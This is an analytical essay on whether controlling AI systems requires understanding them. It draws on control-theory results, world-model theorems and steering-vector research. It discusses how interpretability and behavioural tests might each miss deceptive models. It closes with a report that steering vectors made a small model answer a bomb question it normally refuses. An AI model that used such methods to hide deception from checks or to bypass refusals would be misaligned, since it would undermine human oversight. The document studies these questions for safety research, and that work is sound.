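Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that almost anything counts as a model, in which case neither result helps much to show whether control requires understanding. For example, on a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. It counts as a model because its angle is a function of where the hole is, even though that function is constant.

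The internal model principle has a stricter criterion, under which different states of the outside source must correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani shows that a bicycle's suspension spring meets it. The spring's length follows the height of the ground, but the spring does not predict the next bump. One could also require that the outside source no longer affects the controller once regulation is perfect. A rock on a beach would still qualify if the waves alternate between high and low, the first wave throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and radioactive decay inside the rock acts as a clock. The rock's position and clock together determine the height of every later wave, so somebody could group the rock's states to match the waves. But the rock does not use this match, and in general nobody could identify it without already knowing the waves.

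Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that a controller or a person can use to guide behaviour. The integrator arguably passes this test. Its total w sets the correction directly, and if the error signal stopped arriving, w would keep cancelling a constant disturbance. The objection therefore shows that we can't infer a real model from successful control, though some controllers do contain one.

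Virgo and colleagues accept that having a model is partly a matter of interpretation, and they use this idea to prove a theorem. In their set-up, an observer decides which combinations of controller state and environment state are good. The controller is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the controller and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each controller state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in that set. Because the controller and environment stay in the set, the belief stays true, and it changes from step to step in a way that fits the controller's actions and sensor readings. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, without further assumptions.

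However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute to it one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by building a model. A fixed steering vector is like the doorstop. An observer can say it "believes" that the activations are among those where the vector works, but this belief stays the same whatever the language model is doing.

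### Agents that adapt and generalise

The theorems that best support this view concern systems that do many things well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. Someone can change the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its values, and the agent is told about the change. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent still decides nearly optimally after every such change to any variable, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its success. They reconstruct the model by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model is.

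Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment the doctor has not dealt with in practice. To judge these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof covers almost all environments in which a change can make a different decision best, but it assumes that decisions do not alter the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the result could be extended to decisions that do. An agent that performs well under fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.

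Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act on their environment and pursue goals with several steps. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes completely, and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. It must also be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

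√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot has to push a door ten times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot meets its goal if it begins with action A and the door opens at most r times, or if it begins with action B and the door opens more than r times. The first option succeeds with probability 0.35 for r = 6 and 0.62 for r = 7. An optimal robot therefore switches from B to A at r = 7, and an observer can infer from the switch that each push opens the door with probability of about 0.7.

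With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the formula gives an error of at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions with very inaccurate estimates of how likely rare events are, including some of the events that matter most for safety.

Short-sighted agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The agent only needs to know which action is best. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, however, they recovered good models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

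*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments they can only partly observe. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but it doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds if the agent is competent at far fewer goals.

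### Whose model, and of what?

These results strongly suggest that a very capable AI has knowledge of its world. For steering, though, it matters that the model in Richens and colleagues' theorem belongs to the agent and describes the environment. If the agent is a language model, the theorem concerns what the language model has learned, and the operator may know none of it.

Someone could apply the theorem to the operator instead, treating the operator as the agent and the language model as the environment. An operator who could steer the model through long sequences of goals would then have to know how it responds. But they would only need to know how steering changes whatever they count as the model's state. If that state is the text of the conversation, they don't need to know about representations inside the network. An operator who only wants the next reply to be less toxic is closer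 to the short-sighted agent, which only needs to know which action works best.

The integrator's model describes the disturbance rather than the controlled system. The total w tracks the disturbance, but nothing in the controller records what the disturbance is or where it comes from. The factor 1.2 does appear in the rule, but an error in it does no harm within limits. The internal model principle also doesn't guarantee that hidden variables stay bounded. In the two-state system from the first section, a constant input held the sensor at 1 while x2 grew without limit. Wonham's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the whole system settles down, so an operator would have to show that it does before using the theorem.

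Richens and colleagues' method of extracting world models also gives the behavioural view some support. It needs only the agent's choices, so it works on a system whose weights and activations are secret. They contrast it with the usual method in interpretability research, training a probe, which is a small program that reads some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in each. But Richens and colleagues also concede that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's choices without showing whether the agent uses it to plan, which someone worried about deception would want to know.

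A model can also be useful when it is very incomplete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a model capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The theorems are compatible with an operator knowing a few facts about how the language model responds and nothing about its representations.

### Trust in untested cases

The practical argument does not depend on these theorems. Test results cannot distinguish systems that differ only in untested situations, but someone who knows a system's mechanism can work out what it will do in a situation that has never arisen. According to this argument, only such knowledge justifies trusting a system in untested situations.

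In the two-state system, no one could detect x2 from input and output records, however many they had, but someone with the full equations can calculate its growth without running the system. Likewise, if all the prompts used to test a toxicity vector contain swearing, knowing whether the vector tracks swearing or hostility would help predict its effect on a polite threat.

Richens and Everitt strengthen the argument by claiming that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning that a controller which copes with enough changes must have learned a causal model. This is their answer to the growing use of deep learning to control systems that nobody fully understands, such as the plasma in fusion experiments, which looks like competence without understanding. They hope that researchers will extract these causal models in a form people can read. Richens and colleagues add that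 black-box agents are hard to audit or correct when they have learned more about their environment than their supervisors have.

Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which knowledge of a representation supported correct predictions about new cases. Researchers had trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and they found a representation of the board in its activations. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The researchers could check every prediction because they knew the rules of Othello, but nobody has comparable rules for checking what a language model might represent but not show in its outputs.

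The word "only" in the practical argument is too strong. The proof that the rule u = −1.2·x keeps errors small covers every growth factor from 1.2 to 1.3, so an operator can trust the rule at 1.27 without testing it there. The operator must know that the true factor lies in that range, but this is much less than knowing the system's exact mechanism. In some cases engineers can design a controller from data that fit several systems.

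Knowledge of a mechanism can also be wrong or incomplete. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. A supporter of the practical argument can accept this, because the argument is about what would justify trust, and perhaps nobody can yet meet that standard. But it is a serious objection to any plan that relies on interpretability as the only check. An imperfect tool can still catch deception that behavioural tests miss if the two fail for different reasons. If each missed a fifth of deceptive models and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss one in twenty-five. The real figure would probably be higher, because an AI that is good at hiding from one check may well be good at hiding from the other.

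## The view that the goal decides how much must be known

The behavioural view and the model-based view disagree about whether an operator has to know the controlled system. Neither answer holds in general in control theory, because the knowledge required depends on the goal. An engineer can stabilise some systems knowing only a range for one number, but needs every coefficient to stabilise them optimally. On this third view, whether control requires identification depends on what the controller should achieve and which systems it may have to deal with.

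### One measurement, many systems

In data-driven control, engineers design a controller from recorded inputs and states instead of from known equations. They usually identify the system from the data first, then design a controller for it. But van Waarde, Eising and colleagues showed in *Data informativity* (2019) that it is sometimes possible to design a controller from the data even when the same data are not enough to identify the system.

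The data informativity approach starts from the set of all systems that could have produced the data. The true system is one of them, but the data don't show which, so a controller is guaranteed to work only if it works for all of them. Data are informative for a goal when a single controller achieves that goal for every system in the set.

A system with one state and one input is enough to see how this works:

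x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

Suppose an engineer knows neither a nor b. They start the system at x = 1, apply u = −1, and measure x = 0.5 at the next step. This shows only that a − b = 0.5. The values could be a = 1.5 and b = 1, in which case x grows by half at every step if left alone, or a = 0.5 and b = 0, in which case the input has no effect. But under the rule u = −x, every system that fits the measurement follows x(t+1) = (a − b)·x(t) = 0.5·x(t), so x halves at each step whichever system is the true one.

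The rule works because it repeats the experiment on a different scale. In the experiment, the input was minus the state and the state halved. In a linear system, that input must halve the state from any starting value. No other linear rule has this guarantee, because with u = k·x the growth factor is 0.5 + b·(1 + k), which can be arbitrarily large, depending on b, unless k = −1.

Running the controller doesn't identify the system either. Each new measurement gives a − b = 0.5 again, so a and b would stay as uncertain as they were on the first day, even if the controller worked perfectly for years. To find each value, the engineer would have to break the rule for a step, for example by applying no input.

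Now change the goal. Suppose the engineer wants to bring x to zero while making the sum of x² + u² over all steps as small as possible. This is a case of linear-quadratic control, which Skifstad and colleagues apply to a language model's activations. The best rule is

u = −(a·b·p / (1 + b²·p))·x, where p is the positive solution of p = 1 + a²·p / (1 + b²·p)

and it differs from one consistent system to the next:

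| a | b | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | u = −1.09·x |
| 1 | 0.5 | u = −0.78·x |
| 0.5 | 0 | u = 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | u = −0.27·x |

All four systems fit the measurement, so the engineer can't know which rule is optimal, but they can still bound the cost. Starting from x = 1, the rule u = −x has a total cost of 2.67 for every system consistent with the measurement. That is close to the minimum of 2.63 for the system in the first row and twice the minimum of 1.33 for the system that ignores its input. One measurement is therefore enough to guarantee a cost below 2.7, but not to guarantee the lowest possible cost.

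### Which goals need identification

The general theorems show that fully identifying a linear system with n state variables and m inputs takes at least n + m independent measurements, while stabilising it may take only n. In one example, van Waarde and colleagues record two steps of an unstable system with two state variables and one input. Two of the system's coefficients could still take any value, but the rule u = −x1 − 0.5·x2 stabilises every system that fits the record.

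For linear-quadratic control, they prove that the data must identify the system except in one degenerate case. In that case, the system is already stable, the state adds nothing to the objective after the first step, and the best controller applies no input.

Their results for exact, noise-free data show how much the answer varies:

| Goal | Must the data identify the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Establish that the system is controllable | No |
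| Stabilise it by measuring the whole state | No |
| Minimise a quadratic cost | Yes, apart from the degenerate case |
| Establish that a system without inputs is stable | Yes |
| Stabilise it from outputs, using a controller that acts on its memory of earlier outputs | Yes, if the recorded inputs vary in every available direction |

Checking whether a system is stable can take more information than stabilising it. The measurement a − b = 0.5 was enough to stabilise the scalar system, but it doesn't reveal whether the system would have been stable if left alone, since a could be 0.5 or 1.5. The same controller works in both cases, whereas an inspector has to tell them apart. The last row matters for AI because operators usually steer by a few scores, such as toxicity, rather than by the whole state.

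Establishing controllability is less useful than it sounds. In another example from *Data informativity*, an engineer starts a system at (0, 0) and applies an input of 1, which takes it to (1, 0). An input of 0 then takes it to (0, 1). Every system that fits has the form

x1(t+1) = a1·x2(t) + u(t)

x2(t+1) = x1(t) + a2·x2(t)

where a1 and a2 could be any numbers. All these systems pass the rank test for controllability, because B = (1, 0) and AB = (0, 1) span both dimensions whatever a1 and a2 are. The engineer can therefore be certain that the true system is controllable without having identified it.

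But no single feedback gain is guaranteed to stabilise every system that fits the data. Under the rule u = k1·x1 + k2·x2, the two eigenvalues of the steered system add up to k1 + a2. In a stable system both eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, so their sum lies between −2 and 2. Whatever k1 the engineer picks, the rule fails to stabilise the system with a2 = 2 − k1. The engineer cannot rule that system out, because the data include no step from a state in which x2 was not zero. One more measurement would supply both missing coefficients.

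So an engineer can know that a system is controllable without knowing how to control it. Similarly, a proof that each wanted output can be obtained from a language model with some prompt does not give the operator a rule for choosing prompts.

Aiming only for stabilisation may also only slightly reduce the number of measurements needed, by at most m out of n + m. If the state is an activation vector of 4,000 numbers and there is one steering direction, an operator without other knowledge would still need at least 4,000 independent measurements, instead of the 4,001 needed to identify the system fully.

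### Partial evidence, prior knowledge and noise

Data that don't guarantee a system has a property may still hold information about it. In *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish data for which every consistent system has the property (strong informativity) from data for which at least one does (weak informativity). For controllability, they point out that either none of the consistent systems is controllable or almost all of them are.

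In one of their examples, three recorded steps leave three coefficients undetermined, but in every system consistent with the data, the first state variable doesn't respond to the input. More data from the same system can't change that conclusion, so the engineer should look for another input instead of running more experiments. In a second example, one recorded step fits both a controllable system and an uncontrollable one, and two more steps identify the system.

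"Almost all" here means that the uncontrollable systems take up no volume in the space of possible coefficients. This does not imply that the true system is probably controllable, because real systems often contain exact zeros where two parts have no connection. One example is a hidden component that no available input can reach, and this may be the case that matters for safety.

Prior knowledge can replace measurements. Zhang and colleagues simulate a pendulum balanced upside down on a cart, a system with four state variables. The standard test for controllability needs at least four measurements, so three are not enough. They then add the knowledge that the cart's velocity changes its position in the usual way and has no direct effect on the pendulum. Every system consistent with the three measurements and this knowledge is controllable, even though the masses and the rod's length remain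 unknown and the data still don't identify the system. This knowledge comes from the geometry of the apparatus. Few such facts are available about what happens inside a language model, although its architecture does fix which computations can affect which.

Extra knowledge can also make checking harder. If the engineer knows arbitrary linear relations among the coefficients, checking that every system consistent with what is known is controllable is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large systems.

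Noise weakens these results considerably. Zhang and colleagues consider disturbances that act only in certain known directions but can be any size. Then no amount of data is strongly informative for controllability or stability unless there are no disturbances, because any movement in those directions could be noise. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), a survey of this research by van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, avoids this problem by assuming a bound on the noise.

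If a disturbance of at most 0.1 enters the scalar system at each step, the single measurement places a − b between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rule u = −x eventually keeps x within about 0.25 of zero. Without a limit on the disturbance, the same measurement would guarantee nothing. The operator therefore has to know such a limit already, because the measurement could not have revealed it.

### One controller for a stated set

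The survey describes data-driven design as a form of robust control, in which the data determine the set of systems that one controller has to handle. In ordinary robust control, the engineer states the set in advance. Take a system whose input has a known effect but whose growth factor is uncertain:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −K·x(t)

The steered system is x(t+1) = (a − K)·x(t), which is stable when K lies between a − 1 and a + 1. If a can be anything from 0.5 to 1.3, any K between 0.3 and 1.5 works, since the largest a sets the lower limit and the smallest a sets the upper one. The middle value, 0.9, is the safest choice because x then shrinks to at most 40 percent of its previous size at every step. With K = 0.31 and a = 1.3, x takes about 69 steps to halve.

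Any system with a between −0.5 and 1.6 is easy to stabilise on its own, but no fixed gain K works for all of them, because K would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.5. The engineer has to narrow the range, which takes some measurement of a but not its exact value.

Uncertainty about the direction of an effect is worse than uncertainty about its size. Suppose a is known to be 1.2 and the input has an effect of either +1 or −1. An effect of +1 needs a K between 0.2 and 2.2, and an effect of −1 needs a K between −2.2 and −0.2, so no fixed gain works for both, however accurately the engineer knows a. A single experiment is enough to find the direction, because starting from x = 1, an input of 1 leads to 2.2 if the effect is +1 and to 0.2 if it is −1. Steering vectors raise the same problem. If a vector lowers the probability of harmful replies on some prompts and raises it on others, changing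 its strength can't make it safe on both, and the operator has to learn which prompts it makes safer and which it makes more dangerous.

### The small-gain theorem

Real uncertainty is rarely confined to one coefficient. The small-gain theorem covers a much wider range of unknowns by treating the system as a loop of two parts, one that the engineer knows and one that they don't. The gain of a part is, as lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, define it, the largest amplification from its input to its output. "Size" here can mean the square root of the sum of squares over time. In the form that Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) give, two stable parts make a stable loop if the product of their gains is less than one:

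γ1·γ2 < 1

This is because a disturbance shrinks each time it travels round the loop. If the product is 0.4, a disturbance of size 1 comes back with size at most 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.064, and so on. The total, including the original disturbance, is at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

For the scalar system, the theorem gives the same range of gains as before. A growth factor between 0.5 and 1.3 equals 0.9 plus an unknown part between −0.4 and 0.4. With the rule u = −K·x, the known part of the loop has gain 1/(1 − |0.9 − K|), and the unknown part has gain at most 0.4. The product of these two values is below one exactly when K lies between 0.3 and 1.5.

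The theorem also allows the unknown part to be nonlinear, have memory, or change over time, as long as its gain stays within the bound. The theory goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), which deliberately began without assuming that systems are linear or unchanging. This generality is the best argument for applying robust control to neural networks, because an operator who can bound how strongly the unknown part responds need not know what it computes or represents.

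The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and Griggs and colleagues note that it can't settle whether many loops are stable. For instance, if K is 0.3 and the unknown part is exactly −x, the product of the gains is 2.5, but x is multiplied by −0.4 at each step and shrinks toward zero. For a deep network, the condition may be too cautious to be of much use. If an operator can show only that each of 60 layers amplifies a change by a factor of at most 1.2, the combined bound is more than 50,000, although the network may amplify changes far less on any prompt it actually receives.

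### Optimal controllers without a margin

A controller that is optimal for one system may fail on a system that is almost identical. In the 1970s many engineers used linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which combines an optimal feedback rule with a Kalman filter, an optimal estimator of the system's state from noisy outputs. Researchers had shown that the feedback rule alone, with the whole state measured, tolerates large errors and keeps the system stable even if the input has little more than half its expected effect. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margin for such errors is guaranteed once the estimator is added.

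Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one noisy output. The estimator assumes that the input has its nominal effect, while the true effect is m times as large. The loop becomes unstable if m exceeds

1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the engineer gives to errors in the state, relative to the weight on the input, and σ is the strength of the noise that disturbs the state. When q and σ are both 1, the limit is 1.056, so an input 6 percent stronger than expected destabilises the system. When both are 10,000, an error of one part in ten thousand is enough.

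This bears on the claim that a good controller must contain a model. The estimator contains one, and the controller is fragile because a small error in the modelled effect of the input spoils the estimate on which the rule depends. Raising q makes the controller more aggressive and reduces the margin. Doyle concluded that engineers have to check the margins of each design separately, and suggested that they might improve them by designing the filter for more noise than the system has. That would make the estimator worse for the nominal system but make the controller more tolerant of small differences from it.

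### Adaptive controllers and what they left out

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gain while the system runs, which seems to avoid the need for a stated set. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive methods were stable for systems with unknown coefficients, but the proofs assumed that the engineer knew an upper limit on the system's complexity and how directly the input acts on the output.

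A small example shows how things can go wrong. Let the system be x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + d, with u = −K·x, and let the controller raise K whenever x is not zero:

K(t+1) = K(t) + x(t)²

The rule seems sensible if a higher gain can never do harm, as is true of the simplest systems in continuous time. Without a disturbance, K stops rising once x dies away. With a constant disturbance of 0.1, x never quite reaches zero, so K keeps rising. If K starts at 1, x settles near 0.125 and then shrinks slowly towards 0.05, and anyone watching x would conclude that the controller was improving. After about 250 steps, K passes 2.2, and from then on the loop is unstable because each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

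In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found this kind of drift in the published methods. Those methods change each gain by adding up, over time, the product of the error and another signal in the loop. If both contain an oscillation of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, which makes the gain rise or fall without limit. Every physical system has fast behaviour that the engineer's model omits. Once the gain has drifted far enough, it excites this behaviour and the loop becomes unstable.

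In their simulations, the system was first-order, with transfer function 2/(s + 1), followed by a fast and heavily damped component that the controller's design ignored. A reference signal that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second made the loop unstable. A reference signal at 8 radians per second, with a slightly larger amplitude, did not, but an outside disturbance at that frequency made the loop unstable even when the reference signal was constant. The output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation while one of the gains drifted out of the safe range. A constant disturbance also made the loop unstable eventually. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure, and filtering didn't remove the problem.

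The stability proofs were correct, but every real system violates their assumptions. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the methods only with a safeguard, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström described practical remedies, which he summed up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". They include monitoring whether the signals carry enough information and switching adaptation off when they don't.

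Later work partly solved this problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. Their method keeps the adaptive gain within fixed limits, so it again requires a stated set. Continuously tuning a steering vector from toxicity scores would probably need similar limits, because the scores could stay good while the gain drifted out of range.

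### What the guarantees take for granted

It is tempting to read the scalar example as control from a single measurement and no model. But the engineer also knew that the system was linear, that it had one state variable, and that its coefficients didn't change. Without linearity the guarantee disappears. The nonlinear system

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.5·x(t)³

also moves from 1 to 0.5 under an input of −1, so it fits the measurement perfectly. Under the rule u = −x it becomes x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t)³. Starting from 1, x dies away. Starting from 1.5, it reaches about 6.9 in three steps and goes on growing. The measurement was made at x = 1, and only the assumption of linearity extended it to other values.

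van Waarde and colleagues state this condition openly in their survey: they fix a class of systems and assume that the true one belongs to it. Robust control makes the same assumption about its range of coefficients. Data can refute it, as when no system in the class fits, but a good fit doesn't confirm it.

The set also has to allow for change, because a guarantee that holds for every fixed system in the set may fail for a system that switches between them. For example, one matrix sends (x1, x2) to (2·x2, 0), and another sends it to (0, 2·x1). Applying either matrix twice sends every state to zero, so each is stable on its own. But alternating them, starting with the second, quadruples x1 every two steps. A language model's Jacobian differs from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt, so showing that a controller stabilises each Jacobian separately would not establish that it stabilises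 the sequence.

An engineer can apply every theorem in this section without knowing what the state variables represent, which favours the behavioural view. But the theorems need a bound on how the system responds in untested conditions, and it is hard to see where such a bound would come from except some understanding of the mechanism. This gives the model-based view some support. For a language model with open weights, operators can at least compute responses at as many points as their computing resources allow, but they lack a reason to believe that responses between and beyond those points stay within the same limits.

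### The case for formal control theory in alignment

In *Out of Control* (2025), Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In Perrier's view, most alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Tests and red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, give evidence of safety under specific conditions but do not prove safety under a wider range. Control theorists have worked on that problem for decades, and Perrier thinks their methods are useful even where a system is hard to describe exactly, because they can estimate how much control an operator has.

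The paper also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to government policy. For each layer, researchers would specify its state, what they can measure and what they can change. They could then ask whether a control at one layer supports or undermines a control at another. For instance, a badly designed supply of training data could defeat a good safety filter.

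To show how two layers might fit together, Perrier gives a toy model of training and behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w stands for the network's weights, u is the update the developer chooses, y is a score such as toxicity, and ξ and v are noise. Perrier applies linear-quadratic-Gaussian control to this system and states that the estimator and the rule are jointly optimal even though the controller observes only y.

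The rank test from the first section exposes a flaw in the example. Without an update or noise, the weights don't change, so A is the identity matrix and the rows C, CA, CA² and so on all equal c. The score y therefore shows only one direction in the space of weights. Noise in every other direction accumulates without affecting y or dying away, so the system isn't detectable. If noise acts in more than one direction, the equation for the steady-state filter has no solution. An operator who wants only to keep y near its target can ignore this. But Perrier's objective function also penalises the weights themselves, so unobserved drift adds to the penalty at every step. As in the scalar example, whether the controller is adequate depends on the goal.

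The toy model also treats the wrong quantity as unknown. Developers can read a network's weights exactly, so they don't need to estimate them from a toxicity score. They don't know the vector c, which relates the weights to behaviour. Perrier takes c as known, and in a real network the relation is not linear. Doyle also found that linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the method used here, has no guaranteed margin, so even a correct solution would offer no general protection against small errors in c.

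Perrier answers the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory by arguing that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield bounds. This only partly answers the objection, because robust control requires stated limits on the uncertainty, and nobody has yet stated credible limits for how a frontier model responds to every input it may receive. Another objection is that any formal objective encourages a system to satisfy its letter and miss its point. Perrier replies that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that worst-case methods can allow for it. However, those methods cover only the misreadings of the objective that the designer has included in the set of possible cases.

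A third objection is that researchers would do better to study a network's internal mechanisms. Perrier regards such work as complementary and gives it its own layer. He goes further in the list of future research at the end of the paper, where he calls for tractable and faithful models of AI agents that use insights from interpretability to define the relevant state variables. On this account, control theory can be used to work out how much an operator must know about a given set of variables, but it offers little help in choosing them.

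The transfer is most convincing for narrow goals. An operator who wants to keep one measured score below a limit, on a stated class of prompts and for one version of a model, can at least write down a set, estimate gains over it and look for a controller that works across the whole set. "The model never deceives anyone" is not yet a goal of this kind, because nobody has a measurement that represents it. Without one, an operator can't write down the set of systems that would meet the goal, or use the theory to ask how much they must know to achieve it.

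## Do steering vectors reveal the representations they act on?

Many researchers use steering to decide which internal variables matter. For example, they find a vector that makes a model's replies more honest and conclude that the network uses this vector to represent honesty. That conclusion may not follow, and if it doesn't, the vector may or may not be less useful for steering.

### Many vectors with the same effect

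Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering does not single out a direction. Their proof uses the first-order formula from the first section. If an operator adds α·v to the activations at one layer, the outputs change by roughly

α·J·v

The outputs here are the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token, and J is the Jacobian from that layer's activations to the logits. The null space of J contains the directions that J sends to zero. If n is one of these directions, then

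J·(v + n) = J·v + J·n = J·v

and v + n changes every logit exactly as v does. The same is true of v + 2n, v − 7n and so on. Unless the null space contains only zero, infinitely many vectors steer alike, and nobody can tell from the outputs which one the operator added.

For example, suppose the activations are three numbers, h1, h2 and h3, and the two outputs are h1 + h3 and h2 + h3. Adding v = (2, 1, 0) to the activations raises the outputs by 2 and 1. The direction n = (1, 1, −1) changes neither output, so adding v − 2n = (0, −1, 2) also raises them by 2 and 1. The two vectors are equally long, but v mainly changes h1 while v − 2n mainly changes h3, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, so they point slightly away from each other.

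The result holds for steering at a single layer, at strengths small enough for the first-order formula to be accurate, and only if J has a null space. The architecture does not guarantee one, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation vector has numbers. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on evidence that J has a low *effective* rank, meaning it shrinks most directions to almost nothing. A long enough vector in one of these directions can still change the outputs. If J multiplies a direction by 0.01, adding 100 units of it moves the outputs by one unit.

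The null space can also change with the prompt. Suppose the outputs on a second prompt are h1 + h3 and h2. Then v still raises them by 2 and 1, but (0, −1, 2) changes them by 2 and −1, so someone who compares the outputs on both prompts can tell which vector the operator used. The proof covers all prompts only if some direction lies in the null space for every one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the network's weights fix such directions, so more data would not help, but they did not measure this.

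A version of the problem arises without either assumption when an operator relies on test scores. To first order, the score on one prompt depends only on how far v moves along that score's gradient. A test with one score on each of 100 prompts has at most 100 gradients, so if the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, the operator could change v slightly in at least 3,996 independent directions without affecting any score to first order.

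### The tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v at the middle layer as a difference of means over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered the models on 100 held-out prompts, once with v and once with v plus a random vector of length one at right angles to v. Classifiers scored the replies for the trait. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, values below 0.2 are considered negligible.

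They also compared v with a vector computed differently, the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper does not give the length of v. If it was 10, adding a vector of length one at right angles would turn v by less than six degrees, and the result ought to have nearly the same effect as v. Even a longer random vector would be unlikely to change a trait score much, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, including the one that affects formality.

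Cohen's d would also be close to zero if neither vector had any effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the trait scores from zero strength upwards, but they report no effect size for steering compared with no steering. The comparison of recipes gives a reason to suspect that the effects were small, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the software could equally well have returned the opposite vector. If a component raises formality as much as v does, its opposite should lower formality by about as much. The cosines fall on both sides of zero, which suggests that nobody matched the signs, yet d was small in all ten comparisons. The simplest explanation is that neither vector moved the scores very far.

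Venkatesh and Kurapath also did not measure the rank of the Jacobian. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied appreciably, finding 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. This count describes how activations vary on ordinary prompts, whereas the Jacobian describes how later layers respond to changes in them. For example, if h2 is zero on every ordinary prompt and an output is h1 + 5·h2, then h2 does not vary, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 5. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation vector, 200 prompts cannot show variation along more than 199 directions in any network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown the two null spaces to be the same.

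Their measurements suggest that most random directions affect the logits substantially. When they added to v a random vector of the same length at right angles to it, the logits moved by 54 to 105 percent of the distance that v itself had moved them. They stress that this shift was smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector. In Qwen, the ratio of the two was about 0.71. But J would produce the same ratio if it had no null space and stretched all directions equally. The distance between the tips of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times that length, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

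The perturbed vectors therefore received similar trait scores even though they changed the model's predictions considerably. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it is arguably more worrying for an operator than a true null space, because the classifiers did not detect those changes. A direction in a true null space changes nothing, so it is harmless where someone has tested it.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

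*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a 2024 post from the MATS research programme, gives clearer evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. It starts from a vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model, answer in Python when added at layer 8. The author used gradient descent to find a second vector, at right angles to the first, that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. A third had to be at right angles to both, and so on. More than 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code. The steering plainly worked here, because the main test prompt was a question about bombs that the model normally refuses to answer.

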